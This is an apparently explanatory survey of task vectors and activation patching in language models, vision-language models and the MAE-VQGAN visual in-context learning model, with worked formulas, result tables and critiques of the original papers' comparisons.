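# Task vectors in vision-language models and visual in-context learning models

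## Background: in-context learning and task vectors

In-context learning lets a trained neural network perform a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A task vector is a set of numbers, computed inside the network, that encodes which task to perform. Copying this vector into a new run whose prompt has no examples is often enough for the network to perform the task. Researchers described task vectors in language models in 2023, and in models that read or produce images from 2024 on.

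*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) opens with a simple text example. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't include an instruction to name colors, but two completed pairs are enough for the model to do so. Each completed pair is a demonstration, or shot, and "Corn" is the query, the new input the model has to answer.

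The demonstration, query and answer can also be images. In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) put a photograph next to its segmentation mask (a two-color image that marks which pixels belong to the main object), placed a new photograph underneath, and left the space beside it empty. Their model filled the space with a mask for the new photograph. When the demonstration is a gray photograph and its colored version, the same model colors the query instead, with no change to its weights.

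### Two kinds of model

MAE-VQGAN, a visual in-context learning model by Bar and colleagues, takes example images and a query image and produces an output image. Its prompt is a single picture of 224 by 224 pixels, arranged as a 2×2 grid with the demonstration in the top row, the query at the bottom left and a hole at the bottom right. The model only does inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of a picture. It cuts the grid into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and for each missing patch it outputs probabilities over a fixed vocabulary of visual building blocks. A decoder then turns the most probable blocks into pixels.

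Performance depended heavily on the training data. Bar and colleagues trained on 88,645 figures from computer-vision papers, many of which already show inputs and outputs side by side. They scored segmentation by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true masks by the total area the two cover. The model scored 24 to 30%, depending on the data split, compared with 13 to 18% for copying the demonstration's mask. The same architecture trained only on ordinary photographs scored 2 to 7%. The model trained on figures can therefore learn in context, but the one-demonstration score that a task vector has to match is low.

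A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts each image into a sequence of tokens, which a language model processes along with the surrounding text, so a demonstration can be a photograph of a food followed by the name of its color. Some models use late fusion, in which developers train a connector between a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) studies two models of this type: LLaVA-v1.5, which projects visual features into the language model's representation space, and Idefics2, which its developers optimized for in-context learning with images. Others use early fusion, in which developers train one transformer on both images and text from the start. Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model that passes raw image patches to the transformer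 through only a linear projection. A model that accepts images may still be unable to learn from image demonstrations, as Luo and colleagues report of LLaVA-v1.5.

### Where an activation sits

Both kinds of model are transformers, which handle their input as tokens. A text token is a word or part of one, and an image token corresponds to a patch. For every token the network carries a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

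$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Only the heads move information between tokens. Before projection into the residual stream, a head's output at one token is a weighted average $u = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ of vectors $v_i$ from the tokens it can attend to, where the attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one.

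An activation is any such vector of numbers. An activation in the residual stream is identified by its layer and token, and a head's output is identified by its layer, head and token.

In a language model the demonstrations can reach the query only through these weighted averages, which makes their effect easy to write down. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the sum into demonstration tokens and all the rest and get

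$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would have output with the demonstrations masked, $w$ is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. This is an exact identity. Demonstrations shrink what was there and add something new, and how much of each depends on the query.

### Splitting the computation in two

Write in-context learning as a function of demonstrations and query, $y = F(\text{demonstrations}, \text{query})$. The idea behind every task vector is that this function comes apart:

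$$z = G(\text{demonstrations}), \qquad y = F(\text{query} \mid z)$$

One stage compresses the demonstrations into a task vector $z$, and another applies $z$ to the query without using the demonstrations again. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation and extends the idea to images. Hendel and colleagues had already described the same two stages in different notation.

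In-context learning could have worked without a task vector $z$ that is independent of the query. Attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query, so a model could compare the query with each demonstration and base its answer on the nearest one.

To test whether in-context learning splits into computing a task vector $z$ from the demonstrations and applying it to the query, Hendel and colleagues ran the two steps separately. They gave the model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer L as $z$. Using a dummy query kept the real one out of $z$. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, replacing the arrow's activation at layer L with $z$. They chose L on separate development data, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in the LLaMA models they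 compared. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translation, capitals and plurals, and language models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the saved activation, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the demonstrations conflict. When they put demonstrations of "next letter" in the prompt and patched in the vector for "to uppercase", the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time, so the vector usually overrode the demonstrations. However, all 18 of their tasks have one-token answers, and they left harder tasks as an open question.

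Todd and colleagues reached a similar result independently, but built their vector out of attention heads. For each head they took the mean output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task properly; call it $\bar a_{\ell j}$. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which leaves a prompt $\tilde p$ with no rule to find, replaced the output of that one head with its mean, and measured how far the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

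$$f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A head's average indirect effect is the mean of this rise over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten with the highest effects and summed their mean outputs for a task to get the function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network.

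Adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no demonstrations, and from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled demonstrations. Adding the mean residual stream of a layer instead, with no selection of heads, raised accuracy to only 9.5% and 79.5%, so selecting heads helped. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. The 57.5% is not directly comparable with Hendel and colleagues' 80 to 90%, because the tasks differ and Todd and colleagues tested only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations.

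### Patching, injection and what each can show

Hendel and colleagues replaced an activation, which is called patching, while Todd and colleagues, in their final step, added to one, which is called injection. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) covers both with one formula, $h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$, where $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the vector. Setting α to 0 and λ to 1 gives patching. Setting α to 1 gives injection, with λ as its strength.

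Patching is a general tool for finding where a network holds a piece of information. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model runs on each prompt, then runs on the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the output doesn't change, the information is elsewhere.

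Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. If copying an activation from a working run into a broken one restores the behaviour, this shows that the activation was sufficient. Showing that it was necessary requires copying from a broken run into a working one and seeing the behaviour fail. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two heads carry the same information in parallel, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but breaking only one does no harm, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary.

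Hendel and colleagues' main test and Todd and colleagues' choice of heads are both based on sufficiency. There is also evidence of necessity. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which erasing the outputs of the function-vector heads made in-context learning collapse.

Injecting a vector supports a weaker conclusion than patching does. An injected vector is added to the original activation, so the result depends on the strength chosen. Success shows that the vector can make the model perform the task, but not that the model ordinarily performs it the same way. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) sensibly uses patching to locate information and added vectors to shift behavior.

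Even a clean patching result can mislead. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), patching along a single direction inside an activation can change the output even when part of that direction has no effect on later computation. Averages over heads can also mislead. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some candidate heads in three Pythia language models support the right answer while others suppress it, and that the two effects can nearly cancel. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

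### How the 2023 results have held up

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a fair standard, under which a task vector counts as formed when the model performs almost as well with it as with in-context learning, and better than with no demonstrations. Results by that standard are mixed. Da Silva and colleagues retested Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and function vectors on 11 word tasks and up to 36 models. Hendel and colleagues' vector reached 90% of five-demonstration performance in 35% of the model-task pairs. Function vectors did so in 20% with default settings, and in 52% after a search over strength and number of heads. A handful of heads is not always enough. For capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no real effect until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the total.

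Xiong and colleagues show where the trouble lies. Their figures for Qwen3-8B, a more recent model, with eight demonstrations behind each vector:

| Accuracy (%) | Uppercase | Translation | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K (math problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 100.0 | 68.8 | 67.2 | 76.6 | 90.8 |
| No demonstrations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | 94.5 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.7 |
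| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | 98.4 | 36.7 | 21.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 |

Simple word tasks survive compression fairly well. Reversing a sequence, where the answer depends on every part of the input, mostly does not.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a patched task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration lets the model represent the task only as a rank-one matrix, which maps every input onto a single line. If a task turns x into y and y back into x, both must lie on that line, so y = cx and c² = 1. The model can therefore represent such a two-way task only if it is copying (y = x) or negation (y = −x).

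Experiments on a real model, Llama-7B, supported the prediction. With ten demonstrations, the model switched letters between upper and lower case with 100% accuracy. With a task vector it scored 55%, because it found the right letter but did little better than chance at choosing the case. Task vectors still worked for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), the closest language tasks to c = 1 and c = −1. The proof covers only the simplified transformer, so the claim is still a conjecture for full-size models. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual demonstrations, which is compatible with the conjecture.

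The identity $u = w\,u' + b$ suggests another shortfall of a fixed added vector, which can imitate $b$ but leaves out the rescaling by $w$. When Xiong and colleagues replayed both the rescaling and $b$ at all layers and tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 60.2% on reversal.

### The other "task vector"

The term "task vector" has an older meaning. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), it is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding this vector to a model's weights changes the model itself. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name, and the weight-space meaning is still in use, for instance in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025). From here on, "task vector" always refers to activations.

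### Why images make the search harder

The text methods rely on the fact that a language model processes text from left to right, so the last token before the answer has access to the whole prompt, and the model produces the answer at that position. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues both searched only there, which leaves a few dozen layers or a few hundred heads to try.

An image grid has no such token, because MAE-VQGAN does not process its patches in sequence and its answer fills a quarter of the grid, 49 patches at once. Hojel and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which of these tokens encode the task, and that several might encode it together. Testing heads one at a time can miss a set that works only in combination, so they used REINFORCE, which learns which activations to patch by sampling many choices and favoring those that give low loss.

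Vision-language models write their answers as text, so they still have a last token. Luo and colleagues read the task vector from the same position as the text studies did, the delimiter between query and answer. Images make this harder because each one takes up many tokens. The evidence for the task is spread over far more positions than in a text example such as "Apple → Red", and far fewer demonstrations fit in the prompt.

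## Task vectors in an image-only model

Hojel and colleagues were the first to search for task vectors in a computer-vision model. They tested whether some set of attention-head outputs in MAE-VQGAN, the inpainting model described above, could replace the demonstration in the top row of its grid. They averaged head outputs over many prompts for the same task, then looked for places in the network where patching in these averages makes the model perform the task on a query with no demonstration.

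### Averaging and scoring the activations

MAE-VQGAN has 24 transformer blocks in its encoder and 8 in its decoder. Each block has 16 attention heads, which makes 512 heads in all. Write $i = (l, m, k)$ for the position at block $l$, head $m$ and token $k$. For a demonstration $(x_s, y_s)$ and a query $x_q$ drawn from task $j$, call the head's output at that position $h_i(x_s, y_s, x_q)$. The mean activation is

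$$\mu_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_s, y_s, x_q) \sim D_j}\left[h_i(x_s, y_s, x_q)\right]$$

Averaging should cancel what is specific to one photograph and keep what all prompts for the task share. Hojel and colleagues estimated the means from 100 prompts built from the training images of Pascal-5i, a set of photographs with object masks. They made sure the model already did reasonably well on these prompts.

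To get a first idea of which heads might hold task information, they gave each position a score. A task vector should change a lot from one task to another and only a little between prompts for the same task, so the score compares the two kinds of variance:

$$\rho(i) = \frac{\sum_e \mathrm{Var}\left(h^i_{\text{all}}[e]\right)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_e \mathrm{Var}\left(h^i_{j}[e]\right)}$$

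Here $e$ runs over the entries of the activation, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $h_{\text{all}}$ pools the prompts of every task. Pooled variance equals the average variance within tasks plus the variance between the task means, so with equally many prompts per task the ratio can't fall below 1. But Hojel and colleagues report scores as low as 0.02. Presumably they used only the between-task variance in the numerator, which is also how they describe the score in words.

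For example, a head that outputs a single number might give 4, 5 and 6 on three segmentation prompts and 8, 9 and 10 on three colorization prompts. The variance within each task is then 2/3. The task means are 5 and 9, with a variance of 4, so the between-task score is 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6.

Hojel and colleagues checked whether high-scoring heads sort prompts by task using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Head 3 in block 26 had the top head score, 2.17, and a silhouette of 0.36. Two randomly picked heads scored 0.23 and 0.13, with silhouettes of 0.07 and 0.04. The two lowest-ranked heads, both in block 2, scored about 0.02 and had silhouettes slightly below zero. The agreement is not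 very informative, because both measures are higher when distances between tasks are large and distances within them are small.

The bigger problem is that a high score may reflect only color statistics. A segmentation mask is black and white, while the output of a colorization example is an ordinary color photograph. A head that only measured the amount of black in the top right corner would behave much like the head in the example above and score high, even if nothing later in the network used its output to choose the task. Hojel and colleagues acknowledge this and use the score mainly to build intuition.

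In their own tests, choosing positions by score alone worked worse than choosing them at random. Patching the averages into the top-scoring positions gave a segmentation overlap of 0.150, compared with 0.170 for random positions, and errors on the other three tasks were also higher. They suspect that the model also needs positions that encode the grid's layout, which the demonstration normally supplies.

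The score did help make the search much smaller. It varied widely across the tokens in a head but was fairly even within each quadrant of the grid, which suggested treating the tokens of each quadrant as one group.

### Searching with REINFORCE

In a patched run, the model gets no demonstration. Its encoder receives the 49 patches of the query image, marked as belonging to the bottom left quadrant, and a CLS token, which isn't tied to any patch. The decoder receives these and 49 mask tokens for the missing answer. At each chosen position, the mean activation for the task replaces the head's output.

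Choosing the positions is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. With one on/off switch for each of the 512 heads, there are $2^{512}$ subsets, or about $10^{154}$. The quadrant version has more switches. Each head has one for its CLS token and one for its query tokens, and each decoder head has a third for its mask tokens, for a total of 768 switches in the encoder and 384 in the decoder. With a switch for every token, there would be about 32,000 switches.

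Hojel and colleagues let chance set the switches and trained the odds. Switch $i$ is a Bernoulli variable $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 (patch) with probability $p_i = \sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$ and 0 (leave alone) otherwise. The numbers $\theta_i$ are all that training changes. If $\ell(\alpha)$ is the loss on a labeled image with the switches set to $\alpha$, the quantity to minimize is the expected loss

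$$L(\theta) = \sum_\alpha P_\theta(\alpha)\,\ell(\alpha)$$

Nobody can compute this sum over all settings, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass through an on/off choice. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids both problems. Only $P_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and for any probability $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_\alpha P_\theta(\alpha)\,\ell(\alpha)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim P_\theta}\left[\ell(\alpha)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\alpha)\right]$$

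The gradient is now an average over random settings, and sampling can estimate it. Since the switches are independent,

$$\log P_\theta(\alpha) = \sum_i \left[\alpha_i \log p_i + (1-\alpha_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

The derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the derivative of the whole expression simplifies to $\alpha_i - p_i$. With $N$ samples the estimate for one switch is therefore

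$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell^{(n)}\left(\alpha_i^{(n)} - p_i\right)$$

Every $\theta_i$ starts at −1, so every switch starts with a probability of 0.269. Suppose that in four samples a given switch is on once, with a loss of 0.4, and off three times, with a loss of 0.6 each time. Then

$$g = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[0.4 \times 0.731 + 3 \times 0.6 \times (-0.269)\right] \approx -0.048$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so $\theta$ rises and the switch becomes more likely to be on. With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain step would take $\theta$ to −0.995 and the probability to 0.270. Hojel and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients so that the first step is about as large as the learning rate. That step takes $\theta$ to −0.9 and the probability to 0.289.

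The estimate is noisy. If patching made no difference and all four losses were 0.6, $g$ would still be −0.011, because the switch was on in 25% of the samples instead of 26.9%. The usual remedy is to subtract the average loss from each loss first, which would make $g$ exactly zero here, but the formula Hojel and colleagues give doesn't include this step. More than a thousand other switches also change from sample to sample and affect the same loss. Hojel and colleagues therefore drew 32 samples for each of 10 labeled images at every step and took 600 steps, for a total of 192,000 runs of the model for one task.

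This extra work lets the search find heads that are useful only together. Suppose two heads lower the loss when both are patched but do nothing separately. At the starting probability, both are patched in about 7% of samples, or about two out of 32, and both get credit in those samples.

Hojel and colleagues ran the search in two ways. The task-specific version learns a separate set of switches for each task. The multi-task version learns one set for all tasks, using two labeled images per task, and adds a fifth task in which the model copies its input. They evaluated the switches every 50 steps and kept those that scored best on what they call a held-out test set. This was probably a reserved part of the training data, because they also write that they found the vectors using only training images. If the held-out set overlapped with the final evaluation images, the results below would be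 somewhat too favorable.

### Results on four tasks

The evaluation covers foreground segmentation, brightening photographs whose pixel values have been halved, coloring gray photographs, and filling in a missing square. Segmentation is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap score from the previous section, and the other tasks by mean squared pixel error. Scores are averages over the four splits of Pascal-5i, with 1,000 prompt-query pairs per split.

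| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Low light (lower is better) | Colorization (lower is better) | Inpainting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one demonstration | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| REINFORCE, task-specific | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| REINFORCE, multi-task | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search, task-specific | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
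| Causal mediation, task-specific | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

The task-specific vectors beat the one-demonstration prompt on all four tasks. Error fell by a third on low-light enhancement, by 27% on colorization and by 13% on inpainting. Segmentation improved only slightly, with the score rising by 0.03 in two of the four splits and staying the same in the other two.

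The causal mediation baseline, which adapts Todd and colleagues' method for choosing heads, did much worse than REINFORCE, as one would expect if the useful heads work together. However, Hojel and colleagues always patched the top 25% of activations in this baseline. A better cutoff might have narrowed the gap, as with function vectors in language models.

The greedy search is a stronger competitor. It takes the 17 blocks with the highest scores, tries 100 random settings of their switches, keeps the best, and then flips switches one by one as long as the result improves. On segmentation it came within 0.033 of REINFORCE. On the low-light task, its multi-task version had a lower error than its task-specific version (0.515 against 0.600), even though searching for a single task is easier. This suggests that the greedy search tends to get stuck at settings that aren't the best.

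Hojel and colleagues also tried their search on a language model, Llama 2 7B. The search reached 98.3% accuracy on the past tense of verbs and 95.2% on the capitals of countries. Causal mediation, which tests activations one at a time, reached 88.0% and 82.5%, and putting ten demonstrations in the prompt reached 96.7% and 95.1%. So the search's advantage over causal mediation isn't specific to images. Later researchers used the search on vision-language models to compress prompts with many demonstrations.

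Leaving out the demonstration saves 22.5% of the computation in each run, but the search takes 192,000 runs. If each search run uses as much computation as a patched run, the total savings equal the computation used in the search only after about 660,000 queries on the same task.

### Which parts of the network matter

For segmentation, Hojel and colleagues repeated the search with patching restricted to either the encoder or the decoder. Averaged over the splits, patching only the encoder gave an overlap of 0.125, no better than copying the demonstration's mask. Patching only the decoder gave 0.31, and patching both gave 0.325. The gap between patching only the decoder and patching both may be wider, because the figures for "both" match those of the multi-task vectors on every split, and the task-specific vectors did better.

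It makes sense that the decoder matters more, because the encoder never processes the missing quadrant. The mask tokens first appear in the decoder, so the answer can only form there. Hojel and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision, unlike those in language, are spread over the whole network. Their results support a weaker claim, that for segmentation the decoder contributes most and the encoder adds a little.

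The contrast with language models has also weakened. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing the activation at a single position can fail to transfer a task in language models too, and attributes in-context learning to templates spread over the output. Hendel and colleagues' single-position vectors only had to produce one-token answers, while an image answer has 49 tokens.

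The number of tokens under each switch made a large difference too:

| One switch covers | Segmentation | Low light | Colorization | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single token | 0.35 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| A quadrant | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
| All tokens of a head | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Patching whole heads gave worse results than the original model on every task, probably because it patches both the mask tokens and the query tokens or neither. The mask tokens need task information, but the query tokens encode the picture itself, and replacing them with an average over 100 prompts erases part of it. Surprisingly, patching whole blocks worked better than patching whole heads in the greedy search. Hojel and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller number of options, which leaves fewer poor solutions for the search to get stuck in.

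In the table, single-token switches did better on segmentation and colorization, and quadrant switches did better on low light and inpainting, though the paper's text mistakenly states the reverse. The headline row takes the better of the two for each task. With quadrant switches throughout, segmentation scores 0.338, the same as the original model with one demonstration.

### Is the patched model really better?

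Hojel and colleagues write that task vectors make the model perform "better than the original model", but their comparison gives the task vectors more data. The original model gets one demonstration, drawn without regard to its quality. The vectors contain averages over 100 prompts picked for reasonable performance, and the search then tunes the switches on 10 labeled images. A fair baseline would also use extra labeled data.

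Zhu, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Task-Level Optimal Prompts for Visual In-Context Learning*, provide something close to that, with the same model and segmentation data. They tried each of 16 labeled examples as the demonstration for the others, then used the best one for every query. They did no patching. Random prompts scored 0.335, nearly the same as Hojel and colleagues' baseline, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. The best demonstration scored 0.355. A greedily chosen set of several demonstrations, with their encoder features summed, scored 0.368.

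On segmentation, picking a good demonstration with 16 labeled images does as well as the task vectors or slightly better. On colorization, the best demonstration reduced the error by only 7% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The task vectors reduced it by 27%, though the two figures come from different photographs.

Pixel error is a weak test of colorization, however. *Beyond Model Size* (Khatri, Landgraf et al., 2026) compared several visual in-context learning models with a trivial rule that returns the gray query image unchanged. The rule's error was 0.0089, lower than that of every model, while MAE-VQGAN's was 0.0347. Another model, LVM, colored the pictures sensibly but still had twice the error of the gray copies. A vivid but wrong color adds more error than no color, and small losses of detail in the reconstruction add up.

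The search for task vectors minimizes pixel error and the evaluation measures pixel error, so a set of switches that makes the output duller and smoother would count as an improvement. Hojel and colleagues noticed that some of their outputs were muted or blurry and suggested that minimizing pixel error was the cause. One of their baselines is another warning sign. A greedy search confined to randomly chosen blocks reached only 0.09 on segmentation, so it had plainly not found that task, yet its colorization error of 0.568 was lower than the original model's. Segmentation is the only one of the four tasks without this weakness, and it shows the smallest gain.

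The original model is also a weak baseline. In *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly Good at Visual In-Context Learning*, Oorloff, Sindagi and colleagues (2025) gave MAE-VQGAN the query and its correct answer as the demonstration. The model still did poorly, although it only had to copy the answer. When they put five demonstrations in the prompt instead of one, its segmentation score rose only from 0.350 to 0.364. The prompt is a grid of fixed size, so adding demonstrations shrinks the images, and the model could never use 100 of them this way. Task vectors avoid this limit by averaging activations, which lets a model use many examples even when its prompt has room for very few.

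A more basic doubt is whether the averages encode the task at all. Using labeled images to choose among more than a thousand switches is itself a kind of training, and patching the right positions might push the model toward segmentation whatever values were used. Running the same search with averages from the wrong task would test this, but Hojel and colleagues don't report that control. Their multi-task version answers most of this worry and is better evidence for visual task vectors than the headline comparison. It patches the same positions for every task and changes only the values. Changing the values was enough to switch the model between tasks, with results close to the original on segmentation and inpainting and better on the other two.

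Putting the demonstration back in the prompt alongside the vectors added little. Segmentation fell from 0.353 to 0.346, and low light and colorization also got slightly worse, while inpainting improved from 0.480 to 0.454. So for most of these tasks, the vectors already contain whatever the model would have taken from one example. These results are all evidence that the vectors are sufficient. Hojel and colleagues didn't disrupt the chosen positions in a run with a demonstration, so it remains unknown whether the model depends on them when it learns from a prompt normally.

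They also ran a few experiments without measuring the results. The low-light and inpainting vectors worked on X-ray images, which look nothing like the photographs used to compute the averages, and adding and subtracting vectors seemed to combine two tasks.

### Other image-to-image models

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full procedure in another model that takes example images and produces an image. Later papers mostly just cite the result. Dong and colleagues, for instance, mention it as evidence that task vectors extend beyond language, without testing it again. There is related evidence from three other kinds of models, but it doesn't settle whether the result would replicate.

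LVM is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of images, much as language models are trained on text. It processes its prompt from left to right, so one could look for a task vector at the last token before the answer, as Hendel and colleagues did. Khatri and colleagues studied only its behavior. They found that LVM does poorly when a familiar task comes in an unfamiliar format. In its training data, edge maps had black lines on a white background. Its edge-detection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) was 23.0% when the demonstrations used those colors and 7.5% when the colors were reversed. When the demonstrations showed depth maps in color, most of the models produced something like a segmentation instead, and only MAE-VQGAN roughly followed the prompt.

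Khatri and colleagues conclude that these models use the demonstrations to select a task they learned in training, rather than to work out the mapping from the examples. If they are right, a task vector in such a model would be more like a pointer to a learned task than a description of a new one. That would explain why one average can replace so many different examples. It would also mean that patching may not help much with tasks the model didn't learn in training, and Hojel and colleagues' four tasks are all standard in computer vision.

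*What You Show Is Not What You Get* (Hu and Sucholutsky, 2026) takes the closest look inside another model, SegGPT. SegGPT is a segmentation model whose developers randomized the mask colors in training so that it would have to rely on the demonstration. Hu and Sucholutsky examined cases where the demonstration marks one part of an object, such as a face, and SegGPT also marks much of the rest of the object. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict whether a region is the requested one. With the images held fixed, asking for a region raised the probe's estimate for it by 0.18 on average. The rise was larger, 0.30, in the cases where SegGPT got the extent wrong, so the activations contained the request even though the output did not match it.

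Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so scores and clusters alone aren't enough. Hu and Sucholutsky therefore also changed the activations in 200 of the failed cases, moving those of the unwanted region a quarter of the way toward the background average. The share of this region that SegGPT wrongly marked fell from 69% to 4%, and overlap with the correct part rose from 0.21 to 0.61. Random changes of the same size had no effect, and strengthening the activations of the requested part had almost none. The experiment shows that these activations control the output. But choosing which ones to change required the correct masks, and nothing replaced the demonstration, so the change isn't a task vector in the sense used here.

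Much of the work in this area now uses diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. *VIRAL* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, adapts an image-editing diffusion model to learn from example pairs. No one seems to have extracted a task vector from such a model yet. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*. They studied FLUX.2, which edits images according to a written instruction and a reference picture. They copied the activations of the instruction's tokens from one editing run into another with the same instruction but a different reference picture. The first picture's color and style carried over to the new output, but a person's identity did not. When they turned the copied activations directly into images, an AI judge found the reference color in all of them, the style in 92%, and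 the person's identity in none.

The method is the same kind of patching, and it shows that a few token activations can carry visual information from one run to another. But both runs had the same instruction, so the patching transferred a property of a picture rather than a task. Ge and colleagues also used a single reference picture, whereas in-context learning would use pairs of inputs and outputs.

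Oorloff and colleagues performed in-context learning with Stable Diffusion, an ordinary diffusion model, without training or a task vector. They modified its attention to match each query patch with similar patches in the demonstration's input and collect information from the corresponding places in the demonstration's output. On Pascal-5i segmentation, this scored 0.439 with one demonstration, compared with 0.350 for MAE-VQGAN, and 0.555 with five. In *Embracing Collaboration Over Competition*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept MAE-VQGAN frozen and trained a small add-on that merges several demonstrations into one, with a different mixture for each query patch. Its performance improved with more demonstrations. Both methods use the query to determine what to take from each example. A task vector can't do this because its values are fixed before the query arrives.

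## Where a vision-language model forms its task vector

In *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal*, the first version of their 2025 conference paper, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took the whole task vector from one token at one layer. They could do this because a vision-language model generates its answer one text token at a time. Their approach is much simpler than that of Hojel and colleagues, who had to search over more than a thousand switches because an image answer forms at dozens of tokens at once.

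Each prompt contains five demonstrations, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, and ends with an "A:" that the model has to complete. The final colon, which is the delimiter between query and answer, has no content of its own, but the model predicts the first token of the answer at that position. The colon's activation therefore has to change from representing a colon to representing an answer somewhere between the first layer and the last.

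Luo and colleagues save the residual stream at the colon after some layer $i$ and average it over many sets of demonstrations $S$, to remove what is specific to any one prompt:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_S\left[h_i^{\text{colon}}(S)\right]$$

### Six tasks, each in three forms

Comparing vectors from text with vectors from images requires the same task in both forms. Luo and colleagues built six such tasks and wrote an instruction for each.

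| Task | Text demonstration | Image demonstration | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Greece : Athens | Flag : Athens | The capital city of the country: |
| Country to currency | Italy : Euro | Flag : Euro | The last word of the official currency of the country: |
| Animal to Latin name | Gray Wolf : Canis lupus | Photo : Canis lupus | The scientific name of the animal's species in latin: |
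| Animal to young | Common Dolphin : calf | Photo : calf | The term for the baby of the animal: |
| Food to color | Persimmon : orange | Photo : orange | The color of the food: |
| Food to flavor | Strawberry : sweet | Photo : sweet | The flavor descriptor of the food: |

The pictures come from Wikipedia and tend to show typical, easily recognized examples. The image versions still require an extra step. To recall a capital, the model must first recognize the country from its flag, whereas the text version gives the country's name.

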